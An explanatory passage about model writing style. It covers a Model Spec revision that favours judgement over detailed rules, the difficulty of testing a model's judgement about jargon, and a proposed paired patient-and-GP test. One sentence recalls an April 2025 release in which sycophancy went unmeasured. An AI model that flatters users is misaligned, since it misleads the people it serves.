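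Developers can also try to prevent unclear writing by describing how a model should write. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI removed much of the detailed style advice from its Model Spec and reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care for people, while keeping some firm limits. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement for situations that their instructions don't cover.

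This approach suits jargon quite well. A rule such as "define every technical term" would help the patient who asked about the cough, but it would make a physician read several unnecessary definitions. A model with good judgement could look for clues about who is asking, or give a short explanation and offer more.

A model's judgement about which terms to define is harder to test than whether it follows a rule. Anyone can check whether a response defines its terms, but which terms need defining depends on the reader. If a user complains about jargon, the developer has to work out whether the model misjudged that reader or tends to use too much jargon with everyone.

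Written guidance hadn't been enough in April 2025 either, when the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy but no release test measured it. OpenAI concluded that it needed strong tests to back up its stated goals. For jargon, one such test would ask the model the cough question twice, once as someone who has just started the pill and once as a GP. Patients would judge the first response and GPs the second, and the model would pass only if both groups could use their answer.
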